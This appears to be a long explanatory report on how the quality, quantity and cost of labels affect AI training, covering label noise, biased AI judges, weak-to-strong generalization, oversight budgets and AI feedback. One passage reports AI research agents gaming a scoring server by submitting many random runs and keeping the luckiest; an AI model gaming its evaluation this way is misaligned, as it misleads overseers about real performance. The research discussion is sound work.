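Decision trees are small models by current standards, and neural networks with many layers might memorise the wrong labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested such networks in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They started with correctly labelled images and added many more with labels chosen at random. With handwritten digits, they used 100 random labels for every correct one. Only about 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with 10 from pure guessing, but their best network still recognised 91% of the test digits. With ten random labels per correct one, a network reached 85% accuracy on small photographs in ten categories.

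The networks could still learn from noisy labels because each training step averages over a batch of images. Random labels move the network's parameters in different directions, so their effects roughly cancel out, while correct labels move them in a consistent direction.

This tolerance requires a lot of data. A network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits when random labels outnumbered correct ones ten to one, and 10,000 when they outnumbered them fifty to one. The full training set therefore grew about 23-fold, from 22,000 labels to 510,000. The noise discount predicts a similar increase of 21.5-fold, or (51/11)², because the share of reliably correct labels fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51.

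The networks' accuracy fell as Rolnick and colleagues added more random labels. With the same number of labels, clean ones always gave better results than noisy ones. The experiment therefore supports buying cheap labels only if the money saved pays for enough extra correct ones.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular wrong answers, such as labelling many 4s as 9s. The networks learned almost as well as before as long as the correct label remained the most common one for each digit, but they did worse once a wrong label was about as common. In all these tests, the chance of an error depended only on which digit an image showed, so hard-to-read 4s were no more likely to be mislabelled than clear ones.

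The same tolerance has also been tested more recently in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a wrong reference answer acts as a wrong label. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers replaced, most combinations of model and subject did nearly as well as with clean answers. Results diverged at higher rates. A Qwen model tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but both it and a Llama model did worse on graph problems at 50%.

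Zhu and Kang (2026) disputed stronger claims that models learn well even when every reference answer is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, they found that some of the supposedly wrong answers in earlier datasets were right. After they removed these, models trained on wrong answers did 8–10% worse than models trained on clean ones. They also found that real human errors reduced accuracy by 5–12% in a task of writing database queries. The two papers are compatible, since a dataset with 30% wrong answers still has a correct majority to learn from. But the loss from real human errors is a reason not to rely on experiments with artificial errors.

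### The limit set by bias

So far the errors have been random. A common measure of how far an estimate is from the truth is the mean squared error, which has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n.

Buying more labels reduces only the second part.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate what share of an assistant's answers are acceptable, and the true share is close to 50%. Expert labels are unbiased and each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the mean of n labels has a mean squared error of 0.25/n. An AI judge overestimates the share by 5 percentage points on average, which adds a squared bias of 0.05² = 0.0025 however many labels it gives. Experts reach that error with 0.25/0.0025 = 100 labels, so the judge's estimate can never be more accurate than one based on about 100 expert labels.

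| Labels from the judge | Mean squared error | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0050 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.00275 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 0.002525 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 0.0025 | 100 |

However many labels a biased judge produces, it can match only a limited number of expert labels, and that limit is inversely proportional to the square of its bias. Reducing the bias from 10 points to 1 raises the limit from 25 expert labels to 2,500.

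The better choice therefore depends on the budget. If the judge's labels cost a tenth as much as an expert's, the judge gives the better estimate when the budget would buy fewer than 90 expert labels. Above that, experts are better, and their advantage grows with the budget. A developer with very little money should often use the biased judge, while a large company has more reason to pay for experts, unless it uses a small sample of expert labels to correct the judge's bias.

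Without any expert labels, a developer may not notice that an estimate is biased, because it still becomes more stable as labels accumulate. Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India had the same problem. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys from 2021 with official records and finds that the larger one was less accurate. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%. The smaller had 2,700 respondents, chosen more carefully, and an average error of 14%.

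Bias does less harm in comparisons. If a judge inflates two assistants' acceptance rates by 5 percentage points each, the difference between them is still correct. The reward model in RLHF also learns from comparisons, so a judge that is equally generous to every answer would do no damage there. Uneven bias, such as a preference for long answers, does harm because it changes which answer wins.

### Why independence matters

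Majority voting relies on raters making different mistakes. Suppose instead that two in every ten answers contain a confidently stated false claim that only a specialist would spot, so ordinary raters all wrongly accept them. On the other eight, each rater is right 87.5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each rater's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.875 = 70%, the same as in the earlier example.

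| Number of raters | Accuracy if all mistakes are independent | Accuracy with shared mistakes on 20% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |

With three raters the two cases look almost the same, so a small pilot study could easily miss the difference. With more raters, accuracy in the second case stops rising at 80%, because voting removes the random mistakes but not the shared ones. The raters are unanimous on their shared mistakes, so a developer who keeps only unanimous labels will keep every one of those mistakes. Dorner and Hardt mention the extreme case, in which raters are always right on some items and always wrong on the rest, so voting doesn't improve accuracy.

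Statisticians often summarise shared errors by their average correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The average of k equally reliable raters then has the same variance as the average of

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent raters. With ρ = 0.2, ten raters are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than five. Human errors overlap too, but AI judges may be a harder case, since Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine of them were worth only about two independent votes.

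Shared errors cause the same trouble in training. In the example above, 70% of all labels are correct, but every label on an answer with a confident false claim is wrong. A network that can recognise such answers will learn to approve of them, and will do so more reliably with a larger dataset. This happens even though the overall share of correct labels appears to be well within the range that Rolnick and colleagues found harmless.

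Most results favouring many cheap labels come from experiments with independent errors. Sheng and colleagues flipped labels at random, though they expected real raters' errors to be correlated. Snow and colleagues used real workers, but on short questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, so the workers had less opportunity to make the same mistakes. Their results are a good guide to cheap labels for headlines and word meanings, but a much weaker one for long technical answers.

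To reduce shared errors, a developer needs raters with different information or skills. For the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp its object, a second camera would have helped more than extra raters.

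## What do experiments with a fixed labelling budget show?

A language model learns a great deal in pretraining, which can help it answer correctly where its labels were wrong. The mathematics of noisy labels leaves this out, because it treats the model as learning a task only from its labels. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much pretraining helps and studied how a developer should divide a fixed budget between cheap and expensive labels.

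### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models to supervise larger ones. The team, at OpenAI, wanted a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, and called its accuracy the ceiling. Their main measure was

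performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely.

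| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% with teachers close to the student's size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
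| Preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers |

The preference task matters most for the displacement claim, because a reward model in RLHF has to predict this kind of preference. With a teacher at 65% accuracy and a ceiling of 75%, recovering a tenth of the gap would bring the student to only 66%. Burns and colleagues could not explain why the student recovered so much less of the gap on preferences than on the language questions. Training the student first on the text of the answers, without labels, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, but most of the gap remained.

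Students can beat their teachers because they already have most of the knowledge they need. The labels mainly have to indicate which task to perform, and they can do so even if many are wrong. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment in 2024 with openly available models and found the effect on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. It compared the effect to a statistical prior. A student that copied its teacher's mistakes would fit the labels better than one that answered correctly, but pretraining makes the correct pattern easier to learn. Consistent with this explanation, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes.

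But more weak labels do not always help. A student with unlimited labels from one teacher would eventually learn to imitate it perfectly, including its mistakes, and would recover none of the gap. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap on preferences and 15 on the language questions, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking the student against correct labels.

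Their most successful remedy for the language questions was to train the student partly on its own answers. In its simplest form, the student learns to predict

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's current answer,

where α sets the weight on the student's answer, rounded to 0 for false or 1 for true. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, the student currently classes it as true, and α is 0.5. The target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so training moves the student towards "true" although the teacher leaned the other way. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse. In EleutherAI's replication, with a student of 8 billion parameters, it helped on 16 of 21 datasets, which is too few to rule out chance. The method also has an obvious risk,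 since it reinforces whatever the student gets wrong with confidence.

### Progress on preferences since 2023

Later researchers have recovered much more of the gap on preferences, but they have also found reasons to distrust the measure.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, fits the original results well. It traces the student's limits mainly to the teacher's accuracy and calibration (how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right), and warns against training too long on the teacher's labels. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when teacher and student are closer in size. Both results imply that a developer who keeps the same cheap teacher as students grow should not expect the same benefit.

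A teacher's mistakes may also follow a pattern, for instance because one group of examples was rare in its training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied this case in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* and proposed retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident. They report consistent and substantial improvements over plain fine-tuning.

In one experiment, weak labels did better than human ones. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes training a model of 0.5 billion parameters on 30% of the human preferences from four online forums. The small model then labelled the remaining data, which the researchers used to train models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. These models scored 56.6% on average in comparisons with their starting versions, while models trained on human labels scored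 53.9%. But a separate preference model judged the comparisons, so the result does not establish that people would like the answers better. The weak labels also depended on the 30% that people had supplied.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind. A Qwen student trained on a harmlessness dataset from Anthropic beat its teacher by 1.48 points on that dataset but by only 0.52 on another harmlessness dataset. To preserve more of what the student had learned in pretraining, the researchers then penalised changes to its internal representations. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained with it on helpfulness data still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on a different helpfulness dataset.

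The same study also shows a weakness in the performance gap measure. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap and another −1,315.4%. Scores this extreme arise when the ceiling is barely higher than the teacher, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The measure is therefore least informative where the cheap labels are nearly as good as the expensive ones.

The largest improvement came from AI agents doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Liu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and had recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. One of their simpler methods, which recovered 68% on its own, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most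 confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps.

The agents' methods worked less well in other settings. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the project, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the second best made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been due to chance.

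Strong oversight also contributed more to this success than the description suggests. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against those labels. The correct labels therefore guided the choice of method, even though the students trained only on weak ones. Some agents abused the scores, for example by submitting results from many random starting points and keeping the luckiest. Anthropic disqualified the cheating attempts it found. A developer with only weak labels could not have run the same search or discovered the cheating in the same way.

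### The clean labels used for checking

Older weak supervision methods depended on correct labels in much the same way. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined five of them on eight English datasets, which covered material such as news stories, film reviews, types of question and names in text. Earlier studies had trained only on weak labels, which often came from simple rules, but many had used hundreds or thousands of correctly labelled examples for validation (choosing the training settings and deciding when to stop).

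To test how much the clean validation labels mattered, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with weak ones. In another version, they used no validation labels and picked the settings at random. Either way, the trained models were about as accurate as the weak labels, or worse, so training gave no improvement over using the weak labels directly. Choosing settings with weak labels was no better than choosing them at random.

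The weak supervision methods needed only a few clean labels for validation, and the benefit of adding more usually levelled off at about 30 per class. But training directly on the same clean labels beat these methods on most datasets once there were more than about 10 per class. On one dataset for finding names in text, direct training needed 400 clean sentences to overtake a leading method trained on about 115,000 weakly labelled ones. Weak supervision kept its advantage only with fewer than about five clean labels per class.

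The weak supervision methods usually did worse than training on the clean labels alone, even though they used the same clean labels and all the weak labels as well. The comparison ignored price, so cheaper weak labels would not have changed the result. Zhu and colleagues also pointed out that good labelling rules are not free, since writing them takes experts who understand the language task and can program.

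Training on both weak and clean labels worked better than using the clean ones only for validation. The simplest method, fine-tuning a model on the weak labels and then on the clean ones, matched or beat the more elaborate methods. The weak stage helped less as the number of clean labels grew. With 50 clean labels per class, or 500 cleanly labelled sentences for finding names in text, it added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

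Clean labels were most useful when they contradicted the weak ones. The final model was much worse when more than 70% of the clean labels agreed with the weak labels for the same examples, and best when about half did. A clean label that agrees with the weak one doesn't correct the rule's systematic mistakes, so developers waste much of the expert time they spend on confirming easy cases.

Zhu and colleagues' results show that a comparison is unfair if it counts the cost of strong labels for one method but treats them as free validation data for the other. The results do not establish that a few dozen expert labels would be enough to train an assistant, because the experiments used fairly small models on tasks with a short list of possible answers, and an AI judge makes different mistakes from a keyword rule.

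### Three spending regimes

Mallen and Belrose set the price of a good label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, then searched for the best way to spend each budget. The dollars are notional, since "$1" means the cost of one good label. The real cost could be far higher, and they had in mind problems where it would be.

A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the weak labels, and the student was Llama 3 with 8 billion. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of questions about everyday situations and short texts. The student trained first on weak labels and then on good labels for different examples, the same order as in Zhu and colleagues' simple recipe. Each stage ended when validation results stopped improving, and the validation labels counted towards the budget.

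The table gives the best results from this sequence, averaged over three tasks. The last column expresses the mix of labels as a share of the budget.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Good labels as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | About 50% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | About 96% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 100% |

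Most of the labels in a mix can be weak even when more than half of the money goes to good ones. With a budget of $257, a mix with 90% weak labels contains about 1,200 weak labels for $122 and 135 good ones for $135. With a budget of $1,025, only about $40 goes to weak labels.

Mallen and Belrose distinguished three regimes. In the "quantity-dominant" regime, the budget is too small to buy enough labels of either kind to finish training, and the student learns more from ten weak labels than from one good one. In the "mixed" regime, the developer can afford enough weak labels for the student to learn nearly all it can from them, so any further money is better spent on good labels. In the "quality-dominant" regime, the developer can afford enough good labels for all of training and does not need weak ones. The pattern is similar to the calculation for a biased judge, whose labels are the better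 purchase only below a certain budget.

The boundaries between regimes are approximate. Accuracies varied by one to three points between runs, and in an average over five tasks it was already best to spend $1,024 entirely on good labels. The boundaries also depend on the model that supplies the weak labels. When a larger Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did so, its labels were useful enough alone that mixing them with good labels mattered less.

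Two other techniques improved accuracy without more spending. Adding two example questions with weak answers to each prompt raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%, probably because the examples clarified the task. At $257, buying good labels for the questions the student was least certain about raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. A practical drawback of the second technique is that the experts cannot start until the weak stage is over.

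The budgets omit the cost of training the weak teacher. Mallen and Belrose trained the Qwen model on 8,000 correct labels before using it to make the weak ones. At $1 each, those correct labels would have cost nearly twice the largest budget in the table. Omitting this cost is reasonable if a suitable teacher already exists or will serve for many projects, but cheap labels would be much less attractive to a developer who had to train a teacher from scratch.

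Even large AI companies may not be able to afford the quality-dominant regime for every task, because these budgets are for a single yes-or-no task and an assistant has to do thousands of different things. If an expert label really cost $100, reaching that regime on one task would take about $100,000, so the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes as a smaller one would cover about five tasks. This calculation is too pessimistic where labels for one task also help with others. Still, it suggests that a company with a large total budget could reasonably buy weak labels for most tasks, as the displacement claim predicts.

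### Larger models and label quality

A larger model may need fewer labels to bring out its existing knowledge, in which case a smaller budget would buy enough good labels. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Neither 256 nor 1,024 good labels were reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but both amounts brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with as few as ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted.

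These results strengthened the case for buying fewer, better labels. If a model needs only a few hundred labels, a budget of a few hundred notional dollars can make all of them good ones, and adding many weak labels would help little. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying.

The researchers called this weak evidence. They tested only three models on one benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini differed from the others in more than size. OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions and answer questions, and its fine-tuning service may include undisclosed improvements. GPT-4o-mini also kept its existing output layer, whereas the Llama models had to learn a new one from random starting values. Any of these differences could have reduced the number of labels it needed.

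### Oversight as a budget per action

The experiment followed a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. In July 2024, his *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* called for research on the trade-off between label quality and quantity, and on how it changes with model size. Shlegeris argued that people could usually judge what an AI system had done if they spent long enough on it. But the system does too many things for anyone to spend that long on each.

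On this view, a developer has to choose how much to spend on overseeing each action, and that amount limits how subtle a fault the overseers can find. The example in the discussion under the essay is an AI agent that adds a feature to a program and submits its changes for review. To judge how good the changes are and whether they introduce a security hole, a reviewer has to understand part of the program, the tests and the purpose of the feature. A budget of $1 million could pay for 100,000 such reviews at $10 each, enough for a quick look, or 1,000 at $1,000 each, enough for an expert to investigate properly.

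Shlegeris also separated two ways oversight can be too slow. It can have low throughput, meaning the budget pays for too few labels, or high latency, meaning the labels arrive too late. Late labels can leave AI agents waiting for approval, and they make training less effective when the model keeps changing in the meantime. Hiring more experts raises throughput, but each expert still takes as long to check one piece of work.

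The main rival to the displacement claim is a forecast in the essay. If larger models learn from fewer examples in reinforcement learning, the best strategy for training very capable ones might be to buy "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers use now. That would undercut the displacement claim's first premise and remove much of the economic pressure towards cheap labels.

New training methods could have the same effect as larger models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of RLHF, developed at Google DeepMind, that updates the reward model and the assistant as each batch of preferences arrives. The method estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses that estimate to choose informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched conventional training on 200,000. At a fixed budget, a developer could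 therefore pay ten times as much for each label. The team expects one million labels to match conventional training on one billion, but this thousandfold gain is an extrapolation from much smaller experiments.

Such savings make expensive labels affordable, but a developer could instead spend less, or train the assistant on ten times as many tasks with the same hurried raters. Latency might also become a greater obstacle. Asghari and colleagues' method needs preferences during training, which is hard to combine with the weekly deliveries of human labels that Lambert describes, whereas an AI judge can answer within seconds. Developers using a method that needs fewer labels but needs them immediately could therefore choose AI judges over experts, even when they can afford the experts.

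### Choosing which labels to buy

Mallen and Belrose mostly bought labels for examples chosen at random. Other recent work asks which particular labels are worth their price. Huang and Pinson (2025), in *How to Purchase Labels?*, imagined a market in which many sellers each own one label and a buyer wants to improve a prediction model. The buyer should purchase a label if

expected improvement ≥ seller's price / buyer's value per unit of improvement.

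Suppose a company would gain $1,000 from each one-point reduction in its prediction error. A label that costs $50 is worth buying only if the company expects it to reduce the error by at least 0.05 points. Huang and Pinson estimated the improvement before seeing the label by looking for examples that would most reduce the model's uncertainty, or on which several versions of the model disagreed. In tests on house prices and the energy use of buildings, this method achieved better results than random purchasing and used fewer labels. The models were simple linear ones, and the labels were records such as sale prices, so the buyer had little need to worry about the quality of anyone's judgement.

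Label buyers also have to choose which expert to ask, because a specialist may be worth a high fee on some questions but not on others. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) treats buying labels for fine-tuning as a problem of matching questions to experts. Each question-expert pair has its own cost, and the aim is to find the set of pairs that most improves the language model within the budget.

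Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, considered how to divide money between true answers and cheaper comparisons. In their example, two AI models each estimate how risky a social media post is. A moderator can quickly indicate which estimate looks better, at a cost of 1, or investigate the post and establish the truth, at a higher cost ρ. The purchases must satisfy

ρ × (number of investigations) + (number of quick comparisons) ≤ budget.

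Dong and colleagues proved that some true answers are essential, because if they make up a negligible share of the data, the estimate may settle on a wrong value however much data the developer collects. Quick comparisons are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their cost. The best plan also varies from post to post, with more investigation where it would reduce uncertainty most.

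The proof is about estimating a quantity, such as the relationship between cautious wording and politeness in online requests, not training a language model. It also assumes that a quick comparison always picks the estimate closer to the truth. A hurried moderator would sometimes pick the wrong one, which strengthens the case for investigations.

### From classification to reinforcement learning

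Almost all of these experiments trained models to classify or predict, using examples that the researchers chose in advance. The results apply fairly directly to the first training of a reward model, which also learns from a fixed set of comparisons. They give good reason to expect that extra weak labels will eventually stop helping, and that a developer needs at least some good labels to decide how to train.

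The best proportions may be quite different once reinforcement learning begins, because training then favours any answers that the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but did not use them to train an assistant, so they did not show whether the gains would last under reinforcement learning. The results of Le and colleagues give reason for caution, because some of their reward models lost their advantage over the teacher when only the dataset changed. Good labels bought at the start may also become less relevant as the assistant's answers change, so a developer might have to keep buying them throughout training.

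Reinforcement learning has a further difficulty that better labels alone cannot solve, because an overseer can reward only what the assistant produces. If the assistant never finds a good solution to a hard problem, even a perfect expert has nothing to reward. Mallen and Belrose mention this exploration problem as one reason their results may not carry over.

They also distinguish between eliciting knowledge that a model already has and teaching it something new. In their experiments, training on a few dozen or a few hundred labelled questions improved the model's answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. The case for fewer, better labels is strongest when this is true. Using reinforcement learning to build a new skill may take many more attempts and many more labels, which would again reduce the budget for each label.

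Average accuracy is also a poor guide to safety. The best result in Mallen and Belrose's main experiment was 88%, and their benchmarks were not reliable enough to study accuracy above 99%. At that level, good labels might matter more because they settle unusual cases, or they might matter less if the model already understands the task very well. The experiments therefore offer little guidance to a company that wants to catch one dangerous action in ten thousand.

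Most of the weak labels in these studies came from small models or simple rules, while many cheap labels in practice come from hurried people or from AI judges as large as the student. Burns and colleagues suggested checking whether the results would be similar if primary school children supervised the strongest models. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) is closer to how developers train assistants, because it considers how to divide an annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A direct test of the displacement claim would also vary label quality. It would spend equal sums on weak, mixed and expert labels, train an assistant on each by reinforcement learning, and have experts with plenty of time judge the results.

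## How did AI judges and automatic checks replace human raters in language model training?

In early 2022, OpenAI's contractors supplied all the rankings behind its reward model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a reasoning model trained with far less human judgement. Computer programs scored its mathematics and code, and another AI model chose the more helpful of two answers to general questions. Developers switched in stages, beginning with judgements about harm, and did so only partly to save money.

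### Written principles instead of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. Their previous assistant, trained on human feedback, often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request, because crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers. To correct this with human labels, the team would have had to collect a new set, whereas an AI model could relabel everything as soon as someone rewrote its instructions.

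The instructions were 16 short principles, which the team called a constitution. In the first stage of training, a model that was helpful but not yet harmless answered prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The team's program then asks the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, and the model writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When the program asks for a rewrite, the model advises against the idea. The program ran this critique and rewrite four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model generated the rest. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

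The second stage replaced the raters. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate model received both along with a principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The team read the label from the probabilities that this model assigned to the two options:

label for A = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)].

If the model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.1, the label is 0.75 in favour of A. These graded labels worked much better than recording only the winner. When the labelling model reasoned in writing first, it became far too confident, so the team restricted its labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

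People still judged helpfulness. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness, so AI supplied 57% of its labels. The rest of the training was the same as in RLHF.

Crowd workers who compared the finished assistants found the new one less harmful than the versions trained on human feedback at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. But the team had told these workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, and had not told this to the workers whose labels trained the human-feedback versions. The result is therefore good evidence that AI labels make it easier to change what a model is trained for, but weak evidence that they are more accurate than human labels collected under the same instructions.

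Bai and colleagues presented AI labels as a way to focus on a small amount of high-quality human oversight, and warned that more automation could obscure how decisions are made. The human oversight in this experiment was small in amount but not especially careful, since the team chose the principles ad hoc for research purposes. Each principle determined about 11,400 labels.

### The same comparisons labelled twice

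In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google made the missing direct comparison between human and AI labels. They took existing human preferences on Reddit summaries, helpful conversations and harmless conversations, and had a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. Three people then rated each set of outputs.

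| Outcome, as judged by people | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% | |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% | |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% | |
| Harmless answers from the starting model | | | 64% |
| Harmless answers after human feedback | | | 76% |
| Harmless answers after AI feedback | | | 88% |

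The differences between human and AI feedback on summaries and helpfulness were too small to distinguish from chance, but AI feedback was clearly better on harmlessness. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, which raters tend to like. After a statistical correction for length, the model trained on AI feedback beat the starting model on 59% of summaries, and the model trained on human feedback did so on 61%. Length therefore accounted for much of the apparent improvement, but the two methods remained close.

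The researchers estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Both reward models learned from the same number of labels, so AI feedback was more cost-effective on these tasks.

Combining human and AI labels on summaries brought no benefit. A model trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment did not test a mix with many more AI labels than human ones, which developers might choose because AI labels are cheaper.

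The reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than the one trained on AI labels, for summaries (79.3% against 74.2%), helpfulness (76.0% against 67.8%) and harmlessness (72.1% against 69.7%). The test favoured it because the test labels came from the same source as its training labels. Lee and colleagues concluded that accuracy on such a test is an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model will be. Their comparison of two prompts for the AI labeller also supported this. People preferred the summaries from one prompt 59% of the time, although its reward model was less accurate.

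But the final ratings may also have been too coarse to reveal the weaker reward models' mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a Reddit user paid 5,000 kroner for a computer and about 2,000 for a monitor. The model trained with human feedback gives both prices correctly in its summary, while the one trained with AI feedback says that the computer cost 7,000. The paper presents both as good summaries. The researchers also chose which version of each trained model to show the raters by using an AI judge and briefly looking at a dozen examples, which could have favoured versions that AI judges prefer.

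The tasks were short and needed little special knowledge. The paper recommends treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

### Scoring without a reward model

Because a reward model goes out of date as the assistant changes, Lee and colleagues also tried training without one. They asked an AI judge to score each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and calculated

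score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10),

where P(i) is the probability the judge gives to the score i. A judge divided equally between 7 and 8 thus gives 7.5. People preferred summaries trained this way 60% of the time to those trained through a reward model with labels from a judge of the same size.

For helpful dialogue, the judge and the assistant started as identical models, yet people preferred the trained assistant to its starting version 66% of the time. A model can apparently identify better answers than it usually writes, at least on everyday requests, so a developer may not need human raters or a larger model to supply the labels.

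RLHF used a reward model because paying human raters to score every answer would have been too expensive. An AI judge is cheap enough to score every answer directly.

### How much did the feedback contribute?

By early 2024, many developers of open models were fine-tuning a model on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then training it further on preferences from the more capable GPT-4. The second step brought large gains, which people attributed to AI feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the gains came from switching to a better source of data.

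They tested this by changing which model wrote the answers. In the usual recipe, a model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. In the alternative, it imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. The usual recipe raised most models' scores by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5, but imitating GPT-4 matched or beat the usual recipe for every model they tried. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference step added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude in GPT-4's place.

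A simplified example in the paper suggests why. It ranks 100 possible answers by quality, with the teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher moves the student close to the teacher's level. Feedback on pairs of the student's own answers identifies the better of two mediocre answers, but very few pairs contain an excellent one to reinforce.

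Whichever model had supplied the preferences, GPT-4 or Claude, also scored the results on 805 instructions. This should have favoured preference training, so its failure to win is more convincing. But the study therefore measured AI judges' preferences without checking them against human ratings.

These results weaken the claim that AI preferences are an especially good training signal. They do not favour a return to human labels, because the method that performed best used answers from an AI model and no human judgement. Sharma and colleagues note that people find comparing answers easier than writing them, but for an AI model comparing can cost more than writing, because it has to read both answers first.

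They also cautioned against extending the finding to RLHF, where preference training has well-documented benefits. Contractors paid to write thousands of answers may not write very good ones, but they can still recognise a good answer from a model. The comparison by Lee and colleagues is largely unaffected, because the models they trained on human and AI labels started from similar points.

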